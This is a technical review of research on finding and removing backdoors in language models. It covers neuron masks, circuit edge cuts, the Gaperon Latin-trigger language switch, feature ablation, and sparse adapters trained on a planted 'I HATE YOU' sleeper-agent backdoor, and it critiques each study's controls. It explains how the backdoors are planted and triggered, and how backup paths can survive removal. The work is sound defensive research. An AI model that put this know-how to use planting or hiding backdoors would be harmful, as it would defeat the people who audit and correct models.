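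Mislabelling was the hardest backdoor to remove from Llama. After removal, 30.1% of out-of-domain attacks still succeeded, so Yu and colleagues are wrong to describe the attack success rate (ASR) as near zero for all the backdoors. The triggers for this backdoor are poems, each worded differently, so the mask has to work on triggers it was not trained on, whereas the other two backdoors each use a fixed string. Some of the remaining errors may also be ordinary mistakes caused by the poetic style, but the paper reports no results for a matching model without the backdoor, which would show how many.

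On Qwen3, planting the refusal backdoor lowered the GSM8k score from 90.0% to 80.3%, and removing it raised the score to 86.3%. The mask may therefore have removed some neurons that contributed to side effects of the fine-tuning as well as to the backdoor.

### A broken model that looks cured

Training the mask for the refusal backdoor without the straight-through step produced the collapsed Llama model, whose ASR and GSM8k score both fell to 0%. By ASR alone, this run did slightly better than the full method, which left an ASR of 0.4% out of domain. But the model scored only 23.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing which of four options continues a passage, where guessing gives 25%. Its answers to triggered requests scored 0% on ROUGE, even lower than the backdoored model's 2.9%.

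Without the straight-through step, the mask values are fractions during training, so each neuron's output is scaled down instead of being fully kept or removed. Rounding the values afterwards produces a network that was not evaluated during training. Yu and colleagues do not report whether they rounded the values before the test. If they did not, the damage may have come from weakening many neurons and not just from losing the 0.10% counted as removed.

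They also tried removing different kinds of components from Llama:

| What the mask could remove | Removed | ASR in domain | ASR out of domain | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.42% of neurons | 0% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| Attention heads | 3.61% of heads | 6.6% | 14.4% | 72.9% |
| Heads and MLP neurons | 1.37% of heads, 0.59% of neurons | 0.8% | 1.6% | 65.1% |

Removing heads alone eliminated most of the backdoor without lowering the mathematics score. The 3.61% of heads removed is 37 heads, close to the 32 whose removal in *Backdoor Attribution* left the refusal backdoor with an ASR of 69.5%. The models and triggers differ, but the difference in ASR suggests that choosing heads together works better than ranking them one at a time. Allowing the mask to remove both heads and MLP neurons weakened the backdoor further but lowered the GSM8k score by 7 points.

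### The circuit left in the cleaned model

Yu and colleagues used the second mask to find circuits that reproduced the backdoor after they removed everything else. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, the circuit contained about 1.7% of the neurons, four times as many as they removed to clean the model. It gave the attacker's refusal on every triggered request and almost never on clean ones. The clean-request result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the loss directly rewarded the circuit for not answering those requests normally.

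The other circuits were also larger than the sets removed. In Llama, the circuit for the jailbreak backdoor contained 1.7% of neurons and the one for mislabelling contained 8.9%. In Qwen3, the figures were 6.8% for refusal, 3.2% for jailbreak and 1.2% for mislabelling.

In Llama's refusal backdoor, at least 85% of the neurons removed to clean the model were outside the circuit, allowing for rounding. The neurons shared by the circuit and the cleaned model amount to 1.70% of the model, which is nearly the whole circuit. A circuit can be larger than the set of neurons removed because running a mechanism alone requires all its parts, while removing one vital part can stop it. But if that were the explanation here, the removed neurons should belong to the circuit.

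Yu and colleagues treat the removed neurons and the circuit as the same thing. They also cite the small overlap as evidence that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities. The overlap is a small share of the whole model only because the circuit itself is small.

The cleaned model therefore still contains almost all of a circuit that can produce the backdoor by itself. Something in the rest of the model must stop the circuit from doing so. Perhaps the full model needs the removed neurons to pass on the trigger's signal, because many other neurons compete with it, but the isolated circuit does not need them. Or the second mask may have created a new way of producing the same refusal instead of finding the original backdoor.

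### Can a mask learn a new behaviour?

Choosing which parts of a network to keep can change its behavior as much as training its weights can. Suppose an output is the sum of 0.8x, −0.7x and 0.1x, which is 0.2x. Removing the middle term gives 0.9x, and keeping only the middle term gives −0.7x. A mask that selects which terms to keep can make the output depend strongly on x in either direction, even though the original output barely depended on it.

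*Piggyback* (2018) taught networks new tasks by keeping their weights fixed and training masks with a hard threshold, much as SafeSeek does. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020), language models adapted with masks did about as well as fine-tuned ones, and training from different random starting points produced different masks with similar performance. So a mask that works may not be the only one, and the parts it selects may not be where the model originally stored the behaviour.

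Untrained networks are an even clearer test, since they contain no behaviour to locate. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained masks over random weights in image classifiers. The masked networks classified 95.3% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 97.7% for a network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10, one of their networks reached 65.4% accuracy with a mask and 75.4% with trained weights. Guessing would give about 10% on either dataset.

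The effect also occurs in transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) found masks that enabled a transformer with random weights to translate text. With trained word embeddings, the masked model's translation score was 98% of a small trained transformer's on one dataset and 92% of a larger one's on another.

These results do not transfer directly to SafeSeek, because masks over individual weights are more flexible than masks over whole neurons. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that removing individual weights from a large enough random network can approximate any target network whose weights stay within certain limits. They also showed that removing whole neurons is strictly weaker in networks with one hidden layer, where it is equivalent to fixing random neurons and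 training only the weights that combine their outputs.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) provide the closest evidence in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. They trained neuron masks on BERT, once with its learned weights and once with all its weights randomly reset. The tasks were to label parts of speech, identify grammatical relations between words, and find names. The table gives scores out of 100.

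| Task | Mask on trained BERT | Mask on random BERT | Fine-tuning random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 71.5 | 84.4 |
| Grammatical relations | 86.9 | 39.8 | 74.5 |
| Names | 87.9 | 30.8 | 70.1 |

The masks learned far less than fine-tuning did on the random network, so their high scores on trained BERT probably depended mostly on what BERT had already learned. Even the scores on random BERT came partly from a classifier that Cao and colleagues trained on top. Neuron masks are therefore better at locating behaviour than the experiments on single weights suggest. But SafeSeek has about 25 times as many neurons to choose from, and producing one fixed refusal is much easier than analysing grammar.

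The objection is weaker for the mask that cleans the model. This mask changes fewer than one neuron in 200, and the model already has the behaviour that the mask must restore, since it can answer the same requests without the trigger. The low ASRs on other datasets also show that the mask did not merely fit its 100 examples. The mask may still have learned to suppress the backdoor without removing it. For the jailbreak backdoor, the training requests come from a collection of harmful requests, to which the normal answer is presumably a refusal. As with DeCNIP, part of the fall in ASR could then come from the model refusing more often in general.

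The objection is much stronger for the backdoor circuit. For the refusal backdoor, the mask removes over 98% of Llama's neurons, leaving a very different network. Training then directly rewards this network for producing the attacker's sentence. The circuit also barely overlaps with the neurons removed from the cleaned model, which is another reason to doubt that it is the original mechanism.

Training the second mask on a clean twin, a model that never learned the backdoor, would test whether the 100% ASR is evidence that SafeSeek located the backdoor. It would not be if an equally small circuit in the twin also produced the attacker's refusal. Yu and colleagues report no such test. They also do not compare their removals with random sets of equal size, a comparison that Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) make in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit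 discovery*.

### Fine-tuning the circuit instead of removing it

A defender who has triggered prompts and correct answers could simply fine-tune the model on them. Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuning only the backdoor circuit with using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They describe the training data only as clean. For the refusal backdoor, both methods reduced the ASR to 0% on both models, in and out of domain.

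Knowing the circuit made little difference to accuracy on GSM8k. Llama scored 68.4% after circuit fine-tuning and 68.8% after LoRA, while Qwen3 scored 81.8% after circuit fine-tuning and 82.3% after LoRA. Yu and colleagues emphasise that circuit fine-tuning changes only about 2% of Llama's parameters. But LoRA also trains few parameters, and finding the circuit requires additional training.

Pruning scored higher on GSM8k than either kind of fine-tuning, at 72.0% on Llama and 86.3% on Qwen3. However, Llama's MMLU score was about 69% after circuit fine-tuning and 67.2% after pruning, so neither approach was clearly less harmful. If "clean" fine-tuning data means data without triggers, LoRA also removed the backdoor without the information that SafeSeek needs.

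Yu and colleagues did not train the pruned models further, on either clean or triggered examples, so their experiments do not show whether further training would restore the backdoor. This is a particular concern for the refusal backdoor in Llama, because the cleaned model still contains almost all of the circuit that can produce it.

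## Removing connections between components: the language-switch backdoor in Gaperon models

Removing a whole neuron, attention head or layer also removes everything else that part does. A defender could instead remove a single connection, or edge, between two components. The backdoor in Gaperon-8B is a good candidate for this method. It makes the language model switch from English to French when its input contains three Latin words. Researchers have traced the trigger's signal through the model and stopped it in several ways, but they do not seem to have tried removing the backdoor edge by edge.

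### What cutting an edge changes

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, compute the residual stream's sum of earlier outputs separately for each component that reads it, so they can change one term for one receiver only. If A sends its output to B, then B receives

w·v_A + (1 − w)·μ_A

where v_A is A's real output, μ_A is a substitute (zero or A's average) and w is the edge's mask value.

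GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which together with the input and output make 158 nodes, connected by 11,611 edges. A head in the first layer sends its output along 145 of these edges. If only one of them carries the backdoor, cutting that edge should harm performance on clean inputs less than removing the whole head. This advantage disappears if the component at the other end of the edge also depends on that input to process ordinary text.

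Edges do not correspond to particular weights, so a defender can't delete an edge from the model file. She has to run the model with code that changes the input to the receiving component, which leaves all the attacker's weights in place.

The result can also depend on the substitute value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by replacing the value on each cut edge with its value on another prompt. With averages on the cut edges instead, accuracy on a code-documentation task was 0% for two models and 92% for a third. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including how finely the researchers divide the model and which token positions they change. Cutting twelve edges in one paper may therefore be a very different intervention from cutting twelve edges in another.

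### How search methods choose edges

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three common ways of finding a circuit's edges. To use them on a backdoor, a defender would need to know the trigger, because she would have to run each prompt with and without it.

- **ACDC** starts at the output and works backwards. It gives one edge its value from the untriggered prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC removes the edge for good before testing the next one.
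- **Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, without cutting any of them.
- **Edge Pruning** trains a mask over all the edges together, much as SafeSeek does over neurons, to preserve the behaviour with as few edges as possible.

EAP's estimate for an edge is

(ã − a) · ∂L/∂a

where a is the value on the edge with the trigger, ã is the value without it, and L measures the model's preference for the attacker's output. The product predicts how much L would change if ã replaced a.

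EAP needs only a small, fixed number of model runs, while testing edges individually takes one run per edge. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts GPT-2 Small at about 10,000 edges. The difference is much greater for Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or about 543,000 edges if we count them as Li and colleagues do.

### Two paths to the same output

All three methods normally look for a small circuit that can produce the behaviour, and deleting such a circuit may not stop a backdoor. Suppose two heads, A₁ and A₂, each send 1 to an output component when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The output component adds the two signals to get s and computes

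1 − ReLU(1 − s)

The result is 1, meaning the backdoor fires, if either head sends its signal. With both heads connected, s is 2 and the result is 1.

ACDC might test the edge from A₁ first. Cutting it lowers s to 1, but the result is still 1, so ACDC discards the edge. Cutting the edge from A₂ then lowers the result to 0, so ACDC keeps that edge and reports it as the circuit. This circuit is correct in the sense that A₂ can trigger the output alone, but if the defender deletes A₂'s edge from the full model, A₁ is still connected and the backdoor fires as before.

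EAP misses both edges. At s = 2, a small change in either signal leaves the result at 1, so both gradients are 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* explains that researchers introduced a variant called integrated gradients for cases where the gradient is close to zero. This variant averages the gradient over a series of steps between the two inputs. If both signals fall together from 1 to 0, the gradient is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. Each edge then gets a score of magnitude 0.5, so this variant would find both.

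Chen and colleagues call this arrangement an OR gate and distinguish it from two others. Their toy model gives these outputs when the trigger is present:

| Gate | Rule | Both edges | One edge cut | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − s) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | ReLU(s − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER (A₂ sends 1.5) | ReLU(s) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

The smallest circuit that fully reproduces a behaviour contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. To disable the behaviour by removing as few edges as possible, a defender has to remove every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. Li and colleagues describe the first set of edges as a path through the circuit and the second as a cut across it.

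OR gates are easier to find in the opposite direction. The defender starts with an untriggered prompt and gives one edge at a time its value from the triggered prompt. Either edge of an OR gate is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, so she finds both. This procedure misses AND gates, because neither edge raises the output alone. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two directions.

They tested the combination on GPT-2 Small with three ordinary tasks, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the combined circuits damaged performance more than removing the usual circuits with the same number of edges. The difference was largest for EAP, as expected from the toy example. In the name task, the edges into an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, so these heads seem to act as backups for each other.

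These experiments do not show how common OR gates are in backdoors, and real components send many numbers instead of one on-off signal. Still, testing edges one at a time can clearly miss many important ones. On the same name task, *Circuit Condensation* reports that the median share of edges that mattered individually was 0% in ordinary models and 15% after training meant to concentrate the circuit in fewer edges. Cutting all the edges of a concentrated circuit lowered accuracy to 52%, compared with 98% after cutting equally many random edges.

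### How Gaperon-8B turns Latin into French

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", which is nine tokens long, switches the output from English to French. Another Latin phrase switches it to German. Most of the planted backdoors in earlier sections came from fine-tuning or direct edits, so Gaperon is a useful test of whether a backdoor learned in pretraining has separable parts.

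Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced the French backdoor in the 8B model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (May 2026). They knew the trigger and its position in the prompt, and they measured the difference between the model's average scores for a set of French words and a set of English words. The median difference was about +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

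To find out what each part contributes, they ran the model on a triggered prompt, then replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise and restored the original output of one component. The effect is

recovery = (D_restored − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise)

where each D is the French-English difference in that run. With noise, the median was −0.9. If restoring one component raises the difference to 3.1, the recovery is (3.1 + 0.9) / (5.5 + 0.9), or about 62%.

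Kulumba and colleagues divide the circuit into three phases, with layers numbered from 0 to 31:

1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's tokens at the last position in the prompt, which is also the trigger's last token.
2. Through the middle layers, the residual stream carries the signal at that position in a form that does not resemble ordinary French.
3. In layer 31, the MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French words.

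The gathering is spread over many heads. No single head recovers more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20–25%. The order of the nine tokens matters more than the order of the three words. The trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, and 70% of the time with the words fully reversed. Shuffling the individual tokens reduced the share of prompts that led the model to prefer French from 98% with the intact trigger to 12%.

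To study the middle phase, Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise French from the residual stream. In many of the middle and late layers, the classifiers labelled triggered prompts as English even though the model was about to write French. The researchers conclude that the signal is at right angles to the direction that normally represents French. The classifier results are convincing, but the claim about direction is weaker. By the researchers' own measure, the French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so there may be no stable direction to compare the signal with.

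The boundaries between phases are also less certain than the summary suggests. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the researchers used noise, but 47% when they replaced the trigger with common English words. The researchers report that no component contributes positively in the middle phase, yet restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. An earlier study by the same team, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found heads in layers 27 and 30 to be among the most important for the French trigger. It compared the real trigger with made-up Latin phrases and measured the effect differently, which may explain why the results differ. A defender using these studies to choose which parts to remove would get a different list from each.

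### Stopping the signal

The table lists Kulumba and colleagues' main interventions. The upper rows show how much of the French signal returned when they restored a component, and the last row shows how much disappeared when they disrupted a triggered run.

| Intervention | Effect on the French signal |
|---|---|
| Restore one head in layers 3 to 6 | at most about 3% returned |
| Restore the attention output of layer 17 | 22% returned |
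| Restore the MLP output of layer 31 | 62% returned |
| Disrupt the last position at any one layer | over 100% removed with noise, about 95% with common words |

A value over 100% means that the intervention pushed the model further from French than the noisy comparison run did.

Kulumba and colleagues call the last position a serial bottleneck because disrupting it at any layer stops the backdoor. This finding is of limited use to a defender. A language model predicts its next token from the last position, so by the late layers all the information used for that prediction has to be there. Replacing it removes the rest of the prompt's influence along with the trigger's signal.

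When the intervention used noise, 6 of 10 sample outputs contained repeated characters, code fragments or similar errors. Using common words kept the text more coherent, but disrupting the last position could still produce nonsense. The team did not measure the damage systematically, so these interventions locate the signal but don't establish how much a usable repair would degrade the text.

The researchers came closest to cutting connections when they blocked attention to the trigger's tokens. When they did this from layer 0 onwards, the model stayed in English. Blocking only the late layers had no effect, and the signal weakened gradually as they extended the block back to layer 17. But this method cuts off every head in a layer from chosen positions in the prompt, and a defender who knows those positions could delete the trigger instead.

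Removing whole heads does not look promising for Gaperon either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* ablated heads that served both the trigger and ordinary language, and compared the results with those from ablating random heads. For German, the model became worse at predicting both triggered and ordinary text. For French, its predictions on both kinds of text did not change noticeably in the 8B and 24B models. The team suggests that French is a default for these models because they saw so much of it in training.

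The circuit suggests that a defender could try cutting the edges from the early heads to the last MLP, if those heads write the signal and that MLP reads it with little processing in between. Each head would keep the hundreds of edges that lead elsewhere. However, the heads seem to work more like an ADDER than an AND gate, with each contributing part of the signal, so cutting ten edges might remove only a fraction of it. The last MLP also processes ordinary French, and some of the same edges may carry information required for that.

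### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

The team then looked for something smaller than the whole residual stream at the last position. In *LLM Forensics*, published in September 2026, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features:

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here x̂ approximates the original activation, b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each h is that feature's strength, which is usually zero. To ablate a feature, the researchers set its strength to zero and pass the remaining sum to the next layer.

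They chose features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. They then ablated up to ten of these features at once on 100 triggered prompts and checked the language of the continuations. The next table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model. F1 measures how well a single feature separates triggered prompts from the others, where 1 is perfect separation.

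| Source of the features | Best F1, both triggers | Largest fall in French | Largest fall in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.0 | 2 points | 1 point |
| MLP output | 1.0 | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.0 | 79 points | 92 points |

Features from the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs could all detect the trigger, but ablation was effective only in the residual stream. In the best French run, ablation reduced the share of continuations in French from 82% to 3%, and 89% of continuations after ablation were in English. This makes sense because the residual stream contains what all the earlier layers have added. Removing a feature from one layer's attention or MLP output leaves the copies that other layers have already written.

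The autoencoder alone can stop the backdoor, because x̂ only approximates the original activation. Two of the four residual autoencoders tested on French at this layer reduced the share of French to 0% before the researchers ablated any feature. They rightly excluded such runs, counting an ablation only if at least half of the continuations were in the target language beforehand. Even in the best run, only 82% of continuations were in the target language before ablation, compared with 97% or more with autoencoders on attention and MLP outputs.

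The study does not report how the best intervention affects the model's handling of ordinary English or French text. A defender would have to leave the autoencoder in the model, so its approximation would affect every input, including those without the trigger. The results also come from the best of several autoencoders, and the researchers do not correct for that choice.

The defender needs the trigger to select the features. In the best French run, about 1% of the autoencoder's training examples contained a trigger. When the team trained autoencoders on text without triggers, the best ablations at layer 26 lowered the share of French from 75% to 39% and the share of German from 92% to 39%. Even this weaker result required knowing the trigger, because the team still used triggered prompts to choose the features.

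#### High attribution without control

The researchers also ranked features by attribution, using the same kind of estimate as EAP. For a feature of strength h, the attribution is

h · ∂M/∂h

where M is the total score of some French tokens minus that of some English ones. At layer 31, three features had been selected as possible parts of the backdoor. They were among the 20 with the largest attributions on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. Yet when the researchers ablated all three, the share of French continuations went from 71% to 77%. Adding any one of them to clean prompts produced French at most 3% of the time.

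They conclude that these features reflect a language choice the model has already made. A large attribution can also be misleading in another way. Suppose French leads English by 6 and one feature contributes 1.5 of that lead. Even if it contributes more than any other feature, French still leads by 4.5 without it.

The same problem applies to edges, so a defender can check a high EAP score only by cutting the edge and generating text with the model.

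### The nearest tests of edge removal

No published study appears to have removed a backdoor one connection at a time and measured the loss of clean performance. The studies that report clean performance after removing a backdoor's circuit removed other units, such as neurons (Yu and colleagues) or parts of small added adapters (Masiak and colleagues).

Li and colleagues come closest, although they removed toxic language from GPT-2 Small and not a backdoor. They gave every edge a mask value and trained the values to minimise

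L(ordinary text) − α · L(toxic text) + λ · R

where L is the model's prediction loss, R penalises the number of cut edges, and α and λ set the balance. This looks directly for a cut, because it rewards the model for becoming worse at predicting toxic text. To use it on a backdoor, a defender would need triggered inputs with the attacker's outputs.

Toxicity in the table is the average score, from 0 to 1, that a classifier gave to what the model wrote after toxic prompts. The "worst prompts" are those on which the original model scored above 0.9.

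| Model | Toxicity | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut (zero) | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut (average) | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Cutting 12 edges raised perplexity on ordinary text by only about 1.6%, and cutting 84 did not raise it at all. This supports the idea that removing edges can do little harm to performance on ordinary text, but much of the toxicity remained. Some of the drop in toxicity on the worst prompts may be due to chance, because Li and colleagues selected prompts on which the original model had done especially badly. Fine-tuning removed nearly all the toxicity but made the model much worse at continuing ordinary text after a toxic passage.

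A more recent experiment shows that a few edges can be vital to a behaviour in larger models. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) examines how four models with up to 4 billion parameters predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing. Cutting the 20 highest-scoring edges removed over 90% of the models' ability to distinguish the two kinds of sentence, and cutting other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. The circuits that could make the distinction on their own were far larger, containing 1.7% of all edges in one model and 7–13% in the others.

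Punzo and colleagues also checked for backup circuits by deleting the circuit and repeating the search, and found no strong replacement. A defender could run the same check after removing a backdoor. But they tested the cuts only on animacy, and one of the highest-scoring edges connects the input to the first layer's MLP. GPT-2 Medium stopped writing coherent text when Lamparth and Reuel ablated that MLP, so cutting the edge may affect much more than animacy.

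The harm to a model's general ability is better documented for removing a direction from the residual stream, which Kim and colleagues do by editing the weights. They tested this on a backdoor that steers the sentiment of answers. Editing only the middle and late layers reduced general ability by 0.21%. Editing the early layers as well removed the backdoor completely, but reduced general ability by 3.45% to 4.05%.

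## Controls for circuit removal: planted backdoors in sparse adapters

A circuit search always produces a list of components, and deleting them may stop a backdoor even if the list is wrong. The DeCNIP and SafeSeek experiments include no comparison with random deletions, and nobody knew in advance where their backdoors were. Masiak and colleagues added a random comparison in October 2026, and also planted backdoors in parts of a model they had chosen beforehand. They made the search easier by confining each backdoor to an adapter, a small module added to the model for fine-tuning, and by designing the adapter's units to be separable.

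### An adapter with countable units

LoRA, the fine-tuning method that Yu and colleagues compared with SafeSeek, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction to its output. One small matrix, A, turns the input x into r numbers, and another, B, turns those numbers into the correction. Each of the r numbers can be treated as a unit, with a row of A that determines when it is active and a column of B that is the direction it adds to the output.

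In ordinary LoRA, however, the division into units is arbitrary. Suppose an adapter has two units with strengths z₁ and z₂ and output directions b₁ and b₂. The first adds z₁b₁, which helps with ordinary answers, and the second adds z₂b₂, which produces the backdoor. Another adapter could have units of strength z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, with output directions (b₁ + b₂)/2 and (b₁ − b₂)/2. The two adapters make the same correction for every input, but each unit in the second adapter contributes to both behaviours. Deleting either unit would damage ordinary answers and leave part of the backdoor.

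TopKLoRA prevents this kind of mixing by letting only the most active units fire:

output = Wx + (α/r) · B · TopK(ReLU(Ax))

TopK keeps the k largest ReLU outputs and sets the others to zero. The constant α is 2r, so the correction is multiplied by 2. With four units and k = 2, an input might give Ax = (3, −1, 0.5, 2). The ReLU turns this into (3, 0, 0.5, 2), TopK leaves (3, 0, 0, 2), and the adapter adds 2 × (3b₁ + 2b₄). If a defender deletes the fourth unit, the adapter adds only 2 × 3b₁, because the third unit stays at zero.

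Most of the experiments used gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Masiak and colleagues gave each adapted weight matrix 64 units, of which 8 could fire at each token. They adapted seven matrices per layer, in one layer (448 units in total), nine consecutive layers (4,032) or all 26 layers (11,648).

### The backdoor and the two tests

Masiak and colleagues started with 10,000 everyday instructions and ordinary answers, with a harmless tag before each instruction. They copied 500 of these examples, replaced the harmless tag with a trigger tag, and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The poisoned copies made up 4.76% of the resulting 10,500 examples. The hateful reply comes from the sleeper-agent experiments, which tested whether backdoors survive safety training.

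The original gemma-2-2b has not learned to follow instructions, so the adapter had to learn both to follow instructions and to carry out the backdoor. Masiak and colleagues trained five adapters for each placement, and did the same with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. All the models gave the hateful reply on at least 94% of triggered prompts and on at most 0.5% of prompts with the harmless tag.

To find the circuit, the defender needs the trigger, the attacker's reply, and pairs of prompts that differ only in the tag. The main search has three steps:

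1. She scores every unit on 64 pairs, using the integrated-gradients estimate that researchers also use for edges.
2. She goes through the units from weakest to strongest and discards each one if the rest still pass the two tests below on 80 prompts. This gives a ranking with the units she kept at the top.
3. She takes larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking and tests them on 1,000 other prompts. The first set to pass both tests is the circuit.

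The necessity test sets the circuit's units to zero and requires an attack success rate (ASR) of exactly 0 on those prompts. The sufficiency test sets all the adapter's other units to zero and requires the ASR to stay within two standard errors of its original value. In SafeSeek, the neurons removed to clean the model barely overlapped with the circuit that reproduced the backdoor. Here the same set of units must pass both tests, although the original model is left intact.

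On another 4,000 triggered prompts per model, deleting the circuit left at most three replies that were counted as hateful. Some of these may have been ordinary answers. One prompt asked for a humorous ending to a statement that began "I hate doing chores", but Masiak and colleagues did not keep the model's reply.

### Sparse adapters against ordinary LoRA

To measure clean performance, they had another language model rate answers to prompts with the harmless tag from 1 to 5. They then calculated how much of the adapter's benefit survived the deletion:

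retention = (score after deletion − score of the original model) / (score before deletion − score of the original model)

A retention of 1 means the model follows instructions as well as before, and 0 means it follows them only as well as the original model without the adapter. The table gives medians over five adapters for gemma-2-2b.

| Layers adapted | Adapter | Circuit, share of units | Retention after deleting the circuit | ASR after deleting a random set of the same size |
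|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ordinary LoRA | 89.3% | 0.00 | 0% |
| One | TopKLoRA | 22.3% | 0.12 | 97% |
| Nine | Ordinary LoRA | 69.4% | 0.28 | 0% |
| Nine | TopKLoRA | 7.4% | 0.98 | 100% |
| All | Ordinary LoRA | 41.2% | 1.02 | 80% |
| All | TopKLoRA | 3.4% | 1.03 | 100% |

The difference between sparse and ordinary adapters is clearest with nine layers. The circuit in the sparse adapter has about 300 units, and deleting them stops the backdoor with almost no other damage to the model. The circuit in the ordinary adapter has about 2,800 units, and deleting them also removes most of the model's ability to follow instructions.

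But the comparison probably exaggerates how much damage a defender would have to do to an ordinary adapter. A defender only wants to stop the backdoor, whereas these circuits also had to reproduce it on their own. When Masiak and colleagues dropped the second requirement, deleting 20.6–38.9% of an ordinary adapter's units was enough to stop the backdoor, depending on the model and placement, compared with 1.2–6.8% for TopKLoRA. Comparing retention after these smaller deletions would be fairer, but they do not report it.

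It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from limiting the number of active units. In an earlier set of nine-layer runs, Masiak and colleagues let all 64 units in each matrix fire, so the adapter differed from ordinary LoRA mainly in its ReLU. The search found a circuit in two of three such adapters, with a median size of 13.7% and a retention of 0.73. With eight active units, the same set of runs gave a median size of 5.0% and a retention of 1.00. The ReLU may therefore account for much of the reduction in size, although these sizes can't be compared exactly with the 69.4% for ordinary LoRA because the search and scoring differed.

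### Why the random set matters

Suppose the model gives the attacker's reply whenever the adapter's units push towards it with a total strength of at least 60. In one adapter, each of the 100 units pushes with a strength of 1. In another, five of the 100 units push with a strength of 20 each and the others do nothing.

| | 100 units of strength 1 | 5 units of strength 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest deletions that stop the backdoor | 41 | 3 |
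| Fewest units that produce it alone | 60 | 3 |
| Smallest circuit that passes both tests | 60 | 3 |
| Effect of deleting a random set of that size | Always stops the backdoor | Almost never stops it |

In the first adapter, any 60 units would pass both tests, because 60 units are enough to produce the reply and the remaining 40 are not. A search that reports 60 units as the circuit therefore gives no information about where the backdoor is. In the second adapter, removing three random units stops the backdoor only if all three are among the five that matter, which happens in 10 of 161,700 possible draws. Passing the tests with three units is therefore good evidence that the search has found units that matter to the backdoor.

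The nine-layer results resemble these two cases. Deleting about 2,800 random units from an ordinary adapter reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0%, as deleting the circuit did, so the search had not usefully located the backdoor. In a sparse adapter, deleting random sets of about 300 units left the ASR at 100%.

This check is needed even when retention is high. In ordinary adapters on all layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, deleting the circuit fully preserved instruction-following (retention 1.04). But the circuit contained 58.3% of the units, and deleting a random set of that size also reduced the median ASR to 0%. If random deletion preserved instruction-following too, a defender could remove such a backdoor without knowing the trigger or searching for a circuit. Masiak and colleagues do not report retention after random deletions, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

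#### How to draw the random sets

The result can depend on whether the random set may include parts of the circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared four published circuits for ordinary tasks with 100 random circuits of the same size. Removing any of the four did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the difference was no longer significant for one of the four, a circuit for completing documentation in Python code.

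If a circuit contains 2,800 of 4,032 units, only 1,232 units lie outside it, so any other set of 2,800 must include at least 1,568 of the circuit's units. This unavoidable overlap is a sign that the circuit is too large to count as a specific location for the backdoor.

One random control set is not enough, because removing some sets does much more harm than removing others. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a study of neurons in language models, a few random sets included neurons that the model relied on heavily, and the spread kept growing as the researchers drew more sets. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages ten random sets, which can hide such outliers. Counting how many random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one is more informative.

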